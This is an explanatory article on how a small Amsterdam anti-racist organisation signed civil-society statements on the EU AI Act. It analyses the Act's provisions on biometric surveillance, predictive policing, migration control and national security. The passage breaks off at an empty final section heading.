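# The Racism and Technology Center and the EU AI Act

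## What is the Racism and Technology Center, and how did it take part in the AI Act debate?

The Racism and Technology Center is a small anti-racist organisation in Amsterdam that studies how technology reflects and reinforces racism. Between 2021 and 2023 it signed several joint statements on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The signatories asked lawmakers to ban several forms of discriminatory surveillance and to give people ways to challenge AI systems that harm them. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and only partly met these demands.

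### The center and its founders

The center's founders include two researchers from the University of Amsterdam. Naomi Appelman wrote her doctorate there on how people resist online exclusion and algorithmic discrimination. According to a profile from IHREC, Ireland's human rights and equality commission, she co-founded the center, "a small antiracist NGO" that does advocacy and litigation. Jill Toh, who studies gig workers and the platforms that manage them, is another founder, according to the university's Institute for Information Law (IViR). Hans de Zwart has written for the center's website, according to the publication list on his Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences page, *H. de Zwart (Hans)*.

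The center is very small. Global Policy's interview *#ScholarSpotlight with Jill Toh* says that Toh runs it "with two others" and that it is legally a foundation. The Centre for Digital Policy's profile *Naomi Appelman* calls it "volunteer-led". Its founding year is less certain. In 2021, Appelman, Toh and de Zwart published an opinion piece in the newspaper *Het Parool* accusing the University of Amsterdam of using fine words to hide the racism of proctoring software, which watches students during online exams. By the end of November that year, the center was signing European statements under its own name.

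In a self-description reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Racism and Technology Center* (2022), the center says it uses technology "as a mirror" to make existing racist practices in Dutch society visible. Suppose a fraud-detection model flags people with foreign names more often than others. An engineer may see a fault in the model and retrain it. Someone who takes the mirror idea seriously will also ask what the institution was doing before it had a model, since officials chose the criteria and the data came from past decisions. On that view, the racism can persist even if the model is better calibrated. This probably helps explain why the center was willing to sign calls for outright bans, though the metaphor alone isn't enough to decide which uses of AI should be banned.

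The center describes itself as a support organisation. It offers knowledge, skills and "legitimacy" to anti-racism groups and digital rights groups, two communities that don't always work together. It also publishes commentary, such as a 2023 piece by de Zwart comparing Google's way of representing skin tones with Crayola's crayons. It backed Robin Pocornie, a student who complained that exam software failed to detect her face.

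### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch groups entered the AI Act debate with the recent childcare benefits scandal in mind. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to select childcare benefit applications for staff to check for errors and fraud. One of its indicators was nationality, and applicants who weren't Dutch nationals got higher scores. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand and often treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit or more. The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many with a migration background, and debts ran to tens of thousands of euros. The algorithm was one of several causes. The benefits law was harsh, the courts long upheld a strict reading of it, and officials also singled out groups by nationality without using an algorithm. In July 2020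 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

### How the Act works

The AI Act is in large part a product safety law. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), two American law professors, place its core within the EU's "New Legislative Framework", which the EU also uses for goods such as toys and machinery. Under this framework, the law sets essential requirements, technical standards supply the details, and manufacturers check that their products meet the requirements before selling them. The Act applies this method to software that may affect a person's liberty or income, and sorts AI by risk.

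The top tier consists of prohibited practices, which Article 5 lists, often with exceptions. High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal but must meet special requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most of them count as high-risk because Annex III lists their use. The examples in Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, a joint letter of September 2023, include systems that monitor students, evaluate job-seekers and determine who gets welfare benefits. A third group has only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most other AI faces few or no new obligations under this scheme. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, during the negotiations.

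The Act also divides responsibility between two parties. The provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If a company sells a city a program that scores benefit claims for fraud, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. An authority that builds a system for its own use is both. The early drafts and statements call the deployer the "user", which can be mistaken for the person whose claim is scored, who is neither provider nor deployer.

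The Commission's proposal put most duties on providers. In the joint statement *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), on Amnesty International's site, civil society groups objected that a provider can't foresee everything a system will do once a particular authority uses it on particular people. The proposal also gave those people no individual rights and no route to redress. A product safety law can work that way for a toaster, because the person it might injure is usually the buyer. But a parent whose benefit claim gets a high risk score didn't buy the system and may not know it exists.

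### From proposal to law

EU laws of this kind start with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each agree on their own version. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council vote on the result. The joint statements followed this sequence, with a new statement for whichever institution was about to decide.

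The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The center signed the first broad civil-society response, the November 2021 statement, which went to Parliament, the Council and the national governments and set out nine goals with detailed amendments. The center's name does not appear on two narrower texts from 2022. These were Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice*, from March, and Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), a May open letter on facial recognition and similar techniques in public spaces. The center did sign Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, a statement on migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *163 civil society organisation call on EU* (2022) dates that statement to 6 December 2022. The Council agreed its negotiating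 position the same day.

In April 2023, the center co-signed *European Parliament* (2023), an appeal on Amnesty International's site to members of Parliament who were about to vote. The committee vote followed on 11 May and the plenary vote on 14 June, according to *AI BASED DISCRIMINATION* (2023), a briefing from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR). Parliament's version contained much stronger bans than the Council's, so the trilogue became a dispute over how many of Parliament's bans to keep.

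The center signed the coalition's main text for that stage, *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, published on Access Now's site in July 2023. In September many of the same groups wrote again about one problem, a change that would let developers decide for themselves whether a system on the Annex III list was high-risk. The center is not among the signatories of that text. In December it signed the open letter "Do not trade away our rights!", which appears in ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*. The letter, written as the last round of talks dragged on, is much angrier than the earlier texts and accuses member states of pushing "extremist demands" on police AI.

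The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, titled its press release "Deal reached, but too soon to celebrate". Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which works on migration and surveillance, responded with *A dangerous precedent*. The center was again not among the names on it. The Council approved the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans began to apply in February 2025, and the law set later dates for most of the other rules.

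### Who drafted and who signed

| Statement | Date | Signatories | Named drafters | Did the center sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights in the Act | 30 November 2021 | 114 organisations in the text, 120 on the list | Ten groups, including EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom | Yes |
| Predictive policing | March 2022 | 52 organisations | None; Fair Trials and EDRi led the launch | No |
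| Biometric mass surveillance | 10 May 2022 | 53 organisations, 3 individuals | None; a Reclaim Your Face letter | No |
| People on the move | 6 December 2022 | 163 organisations, 29 individuals | Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Refugee Law Lab | Yes |
| Appeal to Parliament | April 2023 | 76 entries | Fourteen groups, including Bits of Freedom | Yes |
| Trilogue statement | July 2023 | About 150 organisations | Thirteen groups, including Bits of Freedom | Yes |
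| High-risk classification | September 2023 | About 118 organisations | None | No |
| "Do not trade away our rights!" | December 2023 | 60 organisations, 26 experts | None | Yes |
| #ProtectNotSurveil response | March 2024 | 15 organisations, 3 individuals | The coalition, collectively | No |

PICUM, one of the drafters of the migration text, is the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, and Bits of Freedom is a Dutch digital rights group. The first statement kept gaining signatories after publication, and by April 2023 the coalition counted 123 organisations behind it. The April list includes Fair Trials twice. ENAR's *The EU AI Act Must Limit Surveillance* gives the July total as 150. The exact totals don't matter much, because a long list mainly shows how widely a demand was shared, and Amnesty International and a foundation run by three people each count as one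 entry.

The evidence for the center's position on the Act consists mainly of the joint texts it signed. A signature shows that an organisation publicly supported a text, but not that it helped write it or would have prioritised the same demands. A closing note in the November 2021 statement describes the text as the "baseline agreement" among the signatories and adds that some of them hold more specific and more extensive positions. The center may well have been one of those, given what it says about racism and institutions, but its signature alone doesn't show this.

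Drafters choose which demands go into a statement and how far each one goes, while other groups usually get a nearly finished text with a deadline for signing. Bits of Freedom, another Dutch group, is a named drafter of three of the nine statements and signed five more. The center signed five and is not named as a drafter of any. The July 2023 statement lists Bits of Freedom under "Drafted by" and the center under "Signed by". The Centre for Digital Policy notes that Appelman, one of the center's founders, has done consulting work for Bits of Freedom and ENAR, two of the groups behind these texts. Those links could explain how the statements reached the center, but they are not evidence that it helped write them, although a small group can comment on a draft without being credited.

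Jill Toh signed the December 2023 letter as an academic. It lists her among its 26 experts, with "University of Amsterdam" as her affiliation, and lists the center separately among the 60 organisations. Her signature therefore shouldn't count as a second one from the center, and we shouldn't read her personal view into the center's signature.

Disagreement probably doesn't explain the missing signatures either. The July 2023 statement, which the center did sign, calls for bans on predictive policing and on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features), and asks negotiators to undo the change to high-risk classification. Three of the four texts that the center didn't sign cover those same subjects. The fourth, the #ProtectNotSurveil response, carried only the names of the coalition that wrote it. The center is a volunteer organisation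 and may have missed an email or a deadline. Controle Alt Delete, another Dutch group on several of these lists, has a similarly patchy record. It signed in November 2021, March 2022, July 2023 and September 2023, but not in December 2023.

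## How far did the Act meet the demands to ban biometric surveillance and predictive policing?

The center and its allies wanted the EU to ban remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation (using bodily data to sort people into groups such as race or religion), emotion recognition and predictive policing (using data to forecast who will commit crimes or where). The Act restricts all four practices but bans none of them completely.

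Even so, the Commission offered less in 2021. According to the academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's proposal banned manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live biometric identification by police. Parliament added bans on the other three practices in June 2023, while the Council wanted to keep those practices legal. The table compares the demands in the July 2023 statement with the two negotiating positions and the final law.

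| Practice | July 2023 demand | Parliament | Council | Article 5 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification in public spaces | Full ban, live and from recordings, for all actors | Full ban on live use; recordings only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval | Ban on live police use, with exceptions | Ban on live police use, with exceptions |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected attributes, and on any sorting in public spaces | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected attributes | No ban | Ban on inferring certain listed traits |
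| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | No ban | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Ban on forecasts about people, groups and places | Ban on forecasts that rely on profiling people or groups | No ban | Ban on forecasts about people that rely solely on profiling or personality traits |

### Live identification

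In live identification, cameras scan the face of everyone who passes and software compares each one with a watchlist. Parliament had supported a full ban, and the December 2023 deal departed from it, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* notes. Under the final text, police may use live identification in public spaces when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

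- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence on the list in Annex II.

For the third purpose, the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The offences in Annex II include murder, rape and terrorism, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime.

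Suppose the Dutch police want to find a murder suspect at a railway station. Under Article 5, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain, they would have to take these steps:

1. Check that a Dutch law allows this kind of use. Without such a law, the ban applies in full.
2. Limit the search to a specific person, and set limits on its time and place.
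3. Complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case, registration can wait.
4. Get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case, the police can start first, but they must ask within 24 hours.
5. If the authority refuses, stop at once and delete the data and the results.
6. Report the use to the national regulators for AI and data protection.

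Recital 35 also rules out any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based only on the system's output, such as a match, according to the copy of the law by the German data protection firm DATUREX. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles.

Campaigners feared that these exceptions would do more harm than the ban would do good. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, quoted in Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*, said the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition". Strictly speaking, the Act doesn't legalise it, because it authorises no police force to use the technology and the full ban remains in any country that passes no national law. But a minister who wants such cameras can now copy a list of purposes that the EU has already accepted. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) warns that the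 exceptions may help to legitimise the systems. Whether they do depends on the laws that national parliaments pass.

### Recordings and private users

The rules are much looser when police search stored footage or photos. Article 5 doesn't ban this, but the Act treats it as high-risk. The main limits are in Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* gives in full. Police can search for a suspect in any criminal offence, with no list of qualifying offences and no minimum sentence. They have up to 48 hours to ask for authorisation, and the administrative authority that gives it doesn't have to be independent, although a court must be able to review its decision.

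Police need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers a large share of ordinary searches, such as when a shop camera films a theft and the police want to identify the thief.

The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person. Recital 95, also reproduced by DATUREX, adds that police must not use recordings to get around the rules on live use. That could be hard to enforce. If someone breaks a window during a demonstration, the police have an offence to investigate and perhaps hours of footage showing thousands of faces. Their search would have to be strictly necessary and targeted, but the Act lets them judge first what that means.

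These rules don't apply until 2 December 2027, under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then. In the meantime, police searches of recordings remain subject to data protection law and national rules.

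The signatories had asked for a ban that applied to "all actors", but the Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits most processing of biometric data. National regulators have already used the GDPR to forbid remote biometric identification, according to recital 39 in DATUREX's copy of the Act. The gap is therefore probably smaller than it looks, provided that regulators enforce the GDPR.

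### Biometric categorisation and emotion recognition

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that sort individuals by their bodily data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It does not cover inferences about sex, age or disability, although EU equality law protects all three. The Act also contains no general ban on biometric categorisation or automated behaviour detection in public spaces, although the July 2023 signatories had wanted to stop both.

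The exception for police is badly worded. The ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, and Article 5 then adds "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A police lawyer could read this as a separate exemption for any police categorisation, which would remove most of the protection where it matters most. In its guidelines, the European Commission reads it more narrowly, as covering only labelling and filtering, by police and others. Recital 30 gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. On the narrow reading, police could search a photo archive for people with red hair but couldn't run software over a crowd to pick out people it classes as Muslim. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

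Emotion recognition software is supposed to infer what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily signals. The Act bans it in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a call centre can't use it to judge whether an employee sounds cheerful. Police and border authorities can still use it as a high-risk system, for example to judge whether a suspect is lying.

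Recital 44 justifies the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education by citing the imbalance of power in those settings and doubts about the science, including the fact that people express emotions differently across cultures. Both concerns apply at least as strongly in a police interview, where the person has far more to lose. The final line between legal and illegal use therefore seems less justified for emotion recognition than for the other three practices.

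### Predictive policing

Parliament's version would have banned crime forecasts based on profiling. The final text bans them only when they are based "solely" on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the ban "does not outlaw crime prediction and risk assessment practices as such".

One of its examples of a presumably illegal system is a police tool that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover a tool that uses past crime reports to forecast which streets will have burglaries next week, because the guidelines exclude place-based predictions. The July 2023 signatories had asked for a ban that explicitly included "locations or areas".

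Forecasts about places can still single out ethnic groups. The guidelines mention the Dutch police's crime forecasting system, CAS, as an example of crime prediction. The headline of a Vice article on Dutch predictive policing lists "Number of non-Western immigrants" among the indicators. Police using a map built on such data can send more officers to a neighbourhood because of who lives there, without scoring any resident. The ban wouldn't apply if they only stopped more people there, but it might if they used the area's score to rate a particular resident, since recital 42 includes place of residence among personal characteristics.

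Police can also avoid the ban by adding other information to a profile. The Commission says that this information must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a token extra variable shouldn't be enough. The Act also explicitly allows AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This exception most clearly covers people whom the police already have good reason to suspect.

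A Dutch project shows how hard it may be to separate profiling from the use of objective facts. In Roermond, police used sensors to estimate the risk that people in passing cars had come to steal. Amnesty International's *Netherlands* (2020) describes the project as mass surveillance that discriminated against people with Eastern European nationalities. A score based on a foreign number plate looks like profiling. The police could answer that a car's route is an objective fact, but it is hardly "directly linked" to a crime that nobody has committed yet.

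The Dutch Data Protection Authority asked for views on how to interpret this ban. *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom* (2025) proposes that the police shouldn't use risk profiling without a reasonable suspicion against a specific person. It also argues that entries about unsuspected people in police databases shouldn't count as "objective and verifiable facts". Otherwise an officer could stop someone because of a risk profile and log the stop, and the log could later help justify another risk score.

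One example in the Commission's guidelines of a system that would normally be illegal is a tax authority's tool that uses double nationality, place of birth and number of children to look for possible criminal offences. The groups thought it resembled the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal. It does, but the guidelines also exclude individual predictions of administrative offences from the ban, so a benefits office that reclaims money without alleging a crime could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it.

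### Would better accuracy be enough?

In the December 2023 letter, which ARTICLE 19 published, the center and the other signatories give two reasons for a ban: police AI tools are "inherently discriminatory", and predictive policing and biometric categorisation are "ineffective at keeping us safe". The center seems to have published no post of its own on facial recognition or policing under the Act, but the argument about discrimination fits its idea of technology as a mirror.

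A more common complaint, made in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report explores potential harms of increased use of data-driven technologies*, is that identification technologies disproportionately misidentify people from Black and other minority ethnic groups. If that were the whole problem, developers could fix it by training the tools on more varied faces, and the law could allow them once the error rates were low and equal.

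The letter's argument would still apply to a system that made no errors. NL Times' *Millions of passport photos of innocent foreigners in face database* (2023) reports that Dutch police can search foreigners' passport photos alongside their own database. A more accurate algorithm would identify foreigners more reliably but still could not identify Dutch citizens with no police record. Anania Sorri Guta, an Ethiopian journalist who sought asylum in the Netherlands, accepted that the technology might be neutral but still felt that foreigners "are seen as criminals in advance". A police spokesperson replied that an investigating judge must approve access to the photos. This requirement limits how often the police search the photos but does not change whose photos are held.

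Crime forecasts have a related problem because they rely on police records, which partly reflect where officers have looked. If police send more officers to a neighbourhood because of a forecast, they will probably record more crime there, and the forecast will appear more accurate.

Better accuracy doesn't fully answer the objections to these tools, but not every tool needs a ban. Lawmakers could remove the foreigners' photos from police searches and leave the rest of the system in place. The argument for a ban is strongest against software that infers race or religion, because its purpose is to sort people that way. A separate objection to live identification is that the system has to scan everyone to find one person.

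The claim about effectiveness is weaker. The letter offers no evidence for it, and a burglary forecast would need a different test from a tool that guesses someone's religion. *New report says tech is 'super-charging' racist policing* (Greig, 2025) covers an Amnesty International report on British police forces, which similarly argued that there was no good evidence that crime prediction keeps people safe. A lack of evidence that a tool works is a good reason not to buy it, but it doesn't prove that the tool fails.

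### The governments' case

When the Council announced the December 2023 deal, it said the changes for police were needed to preserve their ability to use AI in their vital work. It said the exceptions for live identification covered victims of certain crimes, threats such as terrorist attacks, and suspects in the most serious crimes. In its guidelines, the European Commission adds that crime prediction can help authorities with few staff work more efficiently and act before a crime happens. It cites OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service uses to predict violent reoffending.

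This case is fairly strong when a child has been kidnapped or an attack is imminent. The harm is severe, the police are looking for a specific person, and a court or independent authority must approve the search. The December letter doesn't really address it. But the governments' reasons don't apply to much of what the law permits. Police can search recordings for a suspect in any offence, however minor, and can use emotion recognition without any link to terrorism or kidnapping. The efficiency argument holds only if forecasts are right, and the Commission concedes that historical crime data may "perpetuate or even reinforce biases".

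### Enforcement so far

National authorities have had the power to enforce the bans since August 2025, six months after they began to apply. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent it will fine public bodies such as the police. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

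In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an official advisory body, urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Such a halt would go well beyond Article 5. In July 2026 EU lawmakers added bans to the article on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but they did not change the rules on police and biometric surveillance.

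## Which rules were relaxed for migration control and national security?

In the July 2023 statement, which Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023) reproduces, the center and its allies made four demands about borders and state security. They wanted bans on AI that profiles individual migrants as risks and on predictive systems used to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration". They asked the negotiators to reject the Council's blanket exemption for national security. They also wanted police and migration authorities to publicly register their high-risk systems. The adopted Act meets none of these demands, although it regulates many of the profiling tools the signatories wanted to ban.

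### Why the signatories wanted bans

The December 2022 statement, which the center also signed, contains fuller reasons. Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* reproduces the statement. The center seems to have written nothing of its own about migration and the Act.

The signatories called automated risk assessments of migrants "inherently discriminatory" because they prejudge people on factors outside their control, such as nationality, or on inferences from personal characteristics. This argument is harder to make at a border than in a benefits office, because EU visa rules already sort travellers by passport and the EU's Race Equality Directive doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The law may therefore allow a tool to openly score Nigerians as riskier than Canadians, even though nationality often tracks race. General discrimination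 law offers less help here, which is a reason to want a specific ban.

The groups also worried about forecasts of where people will try to cross borders. Authorities, including those of non-EU countries that guard the routes to Europe, could use them to stop people before they can ask for asylum. This could lead to refoulement, the return of people to a place where they face persecution, which international law forbids. For other migration forecasts, such as those for planning reception places, the signatories asked only for high-risk status. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because the same forecast of boat departures can guide a rescue ship or a patrol that turns boats back.

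The Act gives these forecasts neither status. The high-risk list in Annex III has four entries for migration:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessments of the risk that an individual poses
- tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications
- tools that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks of travel documents.

The Act's high-risk categories do not cover forecasts of migration, such as how many people will arrive from Libya next month. The legal scholar Evelien Brouwer reports in Verfassungsblog's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024) that the EU's border agency, Frontex, has explored such forecasts to support its operations. She accepts that analysing trends looks less intrusive at first glance than scoring a person. But Fathallah argues in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* (2026) that forecasts can also determine where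 patrols go before anyone has set off. The omission is hard to justify, because high-risk status would have made authorities test and document their forecasts while still letting them plan.

### Bans that don't reach the border

The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, so border guards can use AI lie detectors on travellers. The EU has already funded a pilot, iBorderCtrl, in which an animated border guard interviewed travellers while software analysed their tiny movements and scored whether they were lying. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, but Verfassungsblog reports that the EU's Court of Justice accepted commercial interests as a reason to limit disclosure. Article 50(3) requires authorities to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, except where the law permits its use to detect, prevent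 or investigate crime.

The ban on live facial recognition also leaves a gap at borders, because it covers only publicly accessible spaces and recital 19 excludes border control from that term. Fathallah concludes that the Act permits the "unregulated use of AI" to capture migrants' data there. This overstates the gap, because remote biometric identification is still high-risk where it is legal, and data protection law still applies. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition made a similar mistake in March 2024 when it wrote that the high-risk list leaves out biometric identification systems and fingerprint scanners. The fourth migration entry in Annex III seems to cover both if they use AI to identify someone.

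Border authorities may also get a weaker check on false matches. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act doesn't explain when the rule would be disproportionate. The rule covers only remote biometric identification, not all high-risk systems as Brouwer describes, so the waiver matters less than her account suggests. For example, it doesn't affect tools that score visa applications, because the two-person rule never applied to them.

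### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's original text, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an intelligence service or a private contractor. None of the Act's rules apply to these systems, including the bans in Article 5.

The Act's national security exemption is narrower than the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's reading, in which governments can exempt any activity they consider relevant to national security, potentially including migration and policing. Under Recital 24, a system used for both national security and policing stays under the Act, and one built for intelligence agencies comes under it once the police use it for ordinary law enforcement. Annex III also mentions the "security risk" posed by people entering the EU. A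 ministry would therefore struggle to argue that its screening of asylum seekers is exclusively a matter of national security.

However, the ministry makes that judgment first. It doesn't have to register an excluded system or tell the AI regulator about it, so a wrong classification could stay hidden for years. Ibsais (2025), in *AI at the Borders*, notes that EU law doesn't clearly define national security and that governments interpret it differently. In 2020 the Court of Justice linked it to activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, which one family crossing a border without papers plainly can't do. Ibsais also cites *Johnston*, a 1986 sex discrimination case about Northern Ireland's police, to argue that courts must read security exceptions to fundamental rights strictly, but a court can do this only if someone finds out about the system and sues.

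Governments have a legal argument for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU probably couldn't have fully regulated the work of intelligence services. It arguably had more room to regulate the companies that sell them software.

### A register closed to the public

Public authorities must register most high-risk systems in an EU database before using them. Under Article 49(4), entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can access.

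These entries also contain less information. A benefits agency has to include a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, which analyses whom the system may harm, but a migration authority leaves this summary out. The provider of a migration system also leaves out the basic description of its data and operating logic, so a supervisor who opens the entry has to ask for these details separately. Fathallah points out that tests of border systems in real-world conditions go into the closed section too.

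The usual argument for secrecy is that smugglers and criminals could learn how to avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide a tool's risk indicators, but not its existence, supplier or general purpose, which a public entry could give without explaining how to evade the tool.

The closed register would make it much harder for affected people and journalists to know where authorities use AI, but the coalition overstated the effect when it wrote that this would be impossible. Statewatch, for example, obtained hundreds of pages of documents from EU institutions, agencies and working groups for its 2025 report on police and border AI. According to Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, the documents describe how the European Clearing Board, a body of national police officials, worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards.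 But researchers can spend months on requests for such documents, whereas anyone could search a public register in minutes.

### The large migration databases

The EU runs several large databases for migration and policing, including Eurodac (which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints), the Schengen Information System (which holds alerts on people and objects) and ETIAS (which is used to vet visa-exempt travellers). The Commission's 2021 proposal included an exemption for AI in these systems. In December 2022 the center and the other signatories objected that people's protection would then depend on their migration status.

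They won a deadline in Article 111(1) of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), which requires AI components of these databases that enter service before 2 August 2027 to comply by 31 December 2030. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left this rule unchanged.

The 2030 deadline in Article 111(1) covers only AI systems that are part of the listed databases. This is narrower than the "total exemption" until at least 2031 that Statewatch describes for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities. Article 111(1) also makes no exception to the Article 5 bans, which have applied since February 2025, although Brouwer writes that the ban on live facial recognition won't reach police use of these databases until 2031.

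### What could a traveller find out?

Suppose a Brazilian wants to visit Amsterdam. She doesn't need a visa, so under ETIAS she would apply for a travel authorisation before leaving home. The system would compare her data with risk indicators for irregular migration, security and public health. If it found a match, staff in a national office would examine her application. Brouwer wrote in 2024 that this comparison didn't involve AI, but eu-LISA, the agency that manages the databases, had suggested using machine learning to detect suspicious applications.

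If the EU added such a component, Article 5 probably wouldn't ban it, because a prediction that she will overstay isn't normally a prediction of a crime. It would be high-risk, so the provider would have to check the data for bias and document how the system works. The authority using it would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, assign trained people to oversee it and tell her it was using the system on her.

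The starting date depends on when the tool enters service. The table compares a component of ETIAS with a national ministry's tool for scoring visa applications.

| Tool enters service | ETIAS component must comply | National visa tool must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Probably by 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
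| From 2 December 2027 | From first use | From first use |

Even after these dates, the engineer couldn't look the tool up in the public database. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But Article 2(1)(g) applies the Act to affected people "located in the Union", and she is in Brazil. Statewatch concludes that the Act gives no protection to the millions of people who apply from abroad. This is partly wrong, since an authority in the EU must still meet its own duties and she would benefit from a tool with better data. But she probably couldn't demand an explanation, and most people who need a visa or travel authorisation also apply from outside the EU. An asylum seeker already in the Netherlands could demand one, but probably not before 2 December 2027, when the rules that make a system high-risk begin to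 apply.

Data protection law would help the engineer more. It covers EU authorities wherever the applicant lives, so she could ask for the data they hold about her. She could also appeal against a refusal.

### Is there a "parallel legal framework"?

In a March 2024 statement, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition said the law's most harmful aspect may be that it creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. It argued that the exemptions "codify impunity" for surveillance. The center didn't sign the statement.

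Migration authorities have separate, weaker transparency rules under the Act. Otherwise, a migration authority that scores individuals must meet most of the same requirements as a benefits office, including those on data quality and human oversight. The Act does not cover national security systems.

Brouwer also thinks the Act fails migrants, but makes the main legal argument against the charge of impunity: the Act adds to existing protection and doesn't replace it, so authorities must still obey data protection law, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that the Act leaves data protection law intact, apart from limited rules on bias checks and supervised testing.

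Courts have already used this older law to set limits. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about airline passenger data, the Court of Justice prohibited the use of self-learning systems to set risk profiles. It also held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so they can decide whether to challenge them. For passenger data, the prohibition is stricter than the Act, which generally allows self-learning systems that meet its high-risk requirements. It is less clear whether the prohibition also covers visa or ETIAS screening. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the right to privacy to facial recognition in public places.

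Even so, a refused traveller who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to ask how it did so. If she finds out, she must bring a case from abroad, possibly in a language she doesn't speak, and her file won't show whether the tool treats other people of her nationality or ethnicity the same way. Public registration would have given journalists and anti-racism groups a place to start looking for patterns in how the tool treats different groups.

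The reply is also weakest for national security, where the Act's exclusion is broadest. EU data protection law doesn't cover national security activities that fall outside EU law, and the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. The Convention still applies, but people normally have to go through their national courts before bringing a case in Strasbourg.

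## Would the Act's safeguards catch a discriminatory algorithm?

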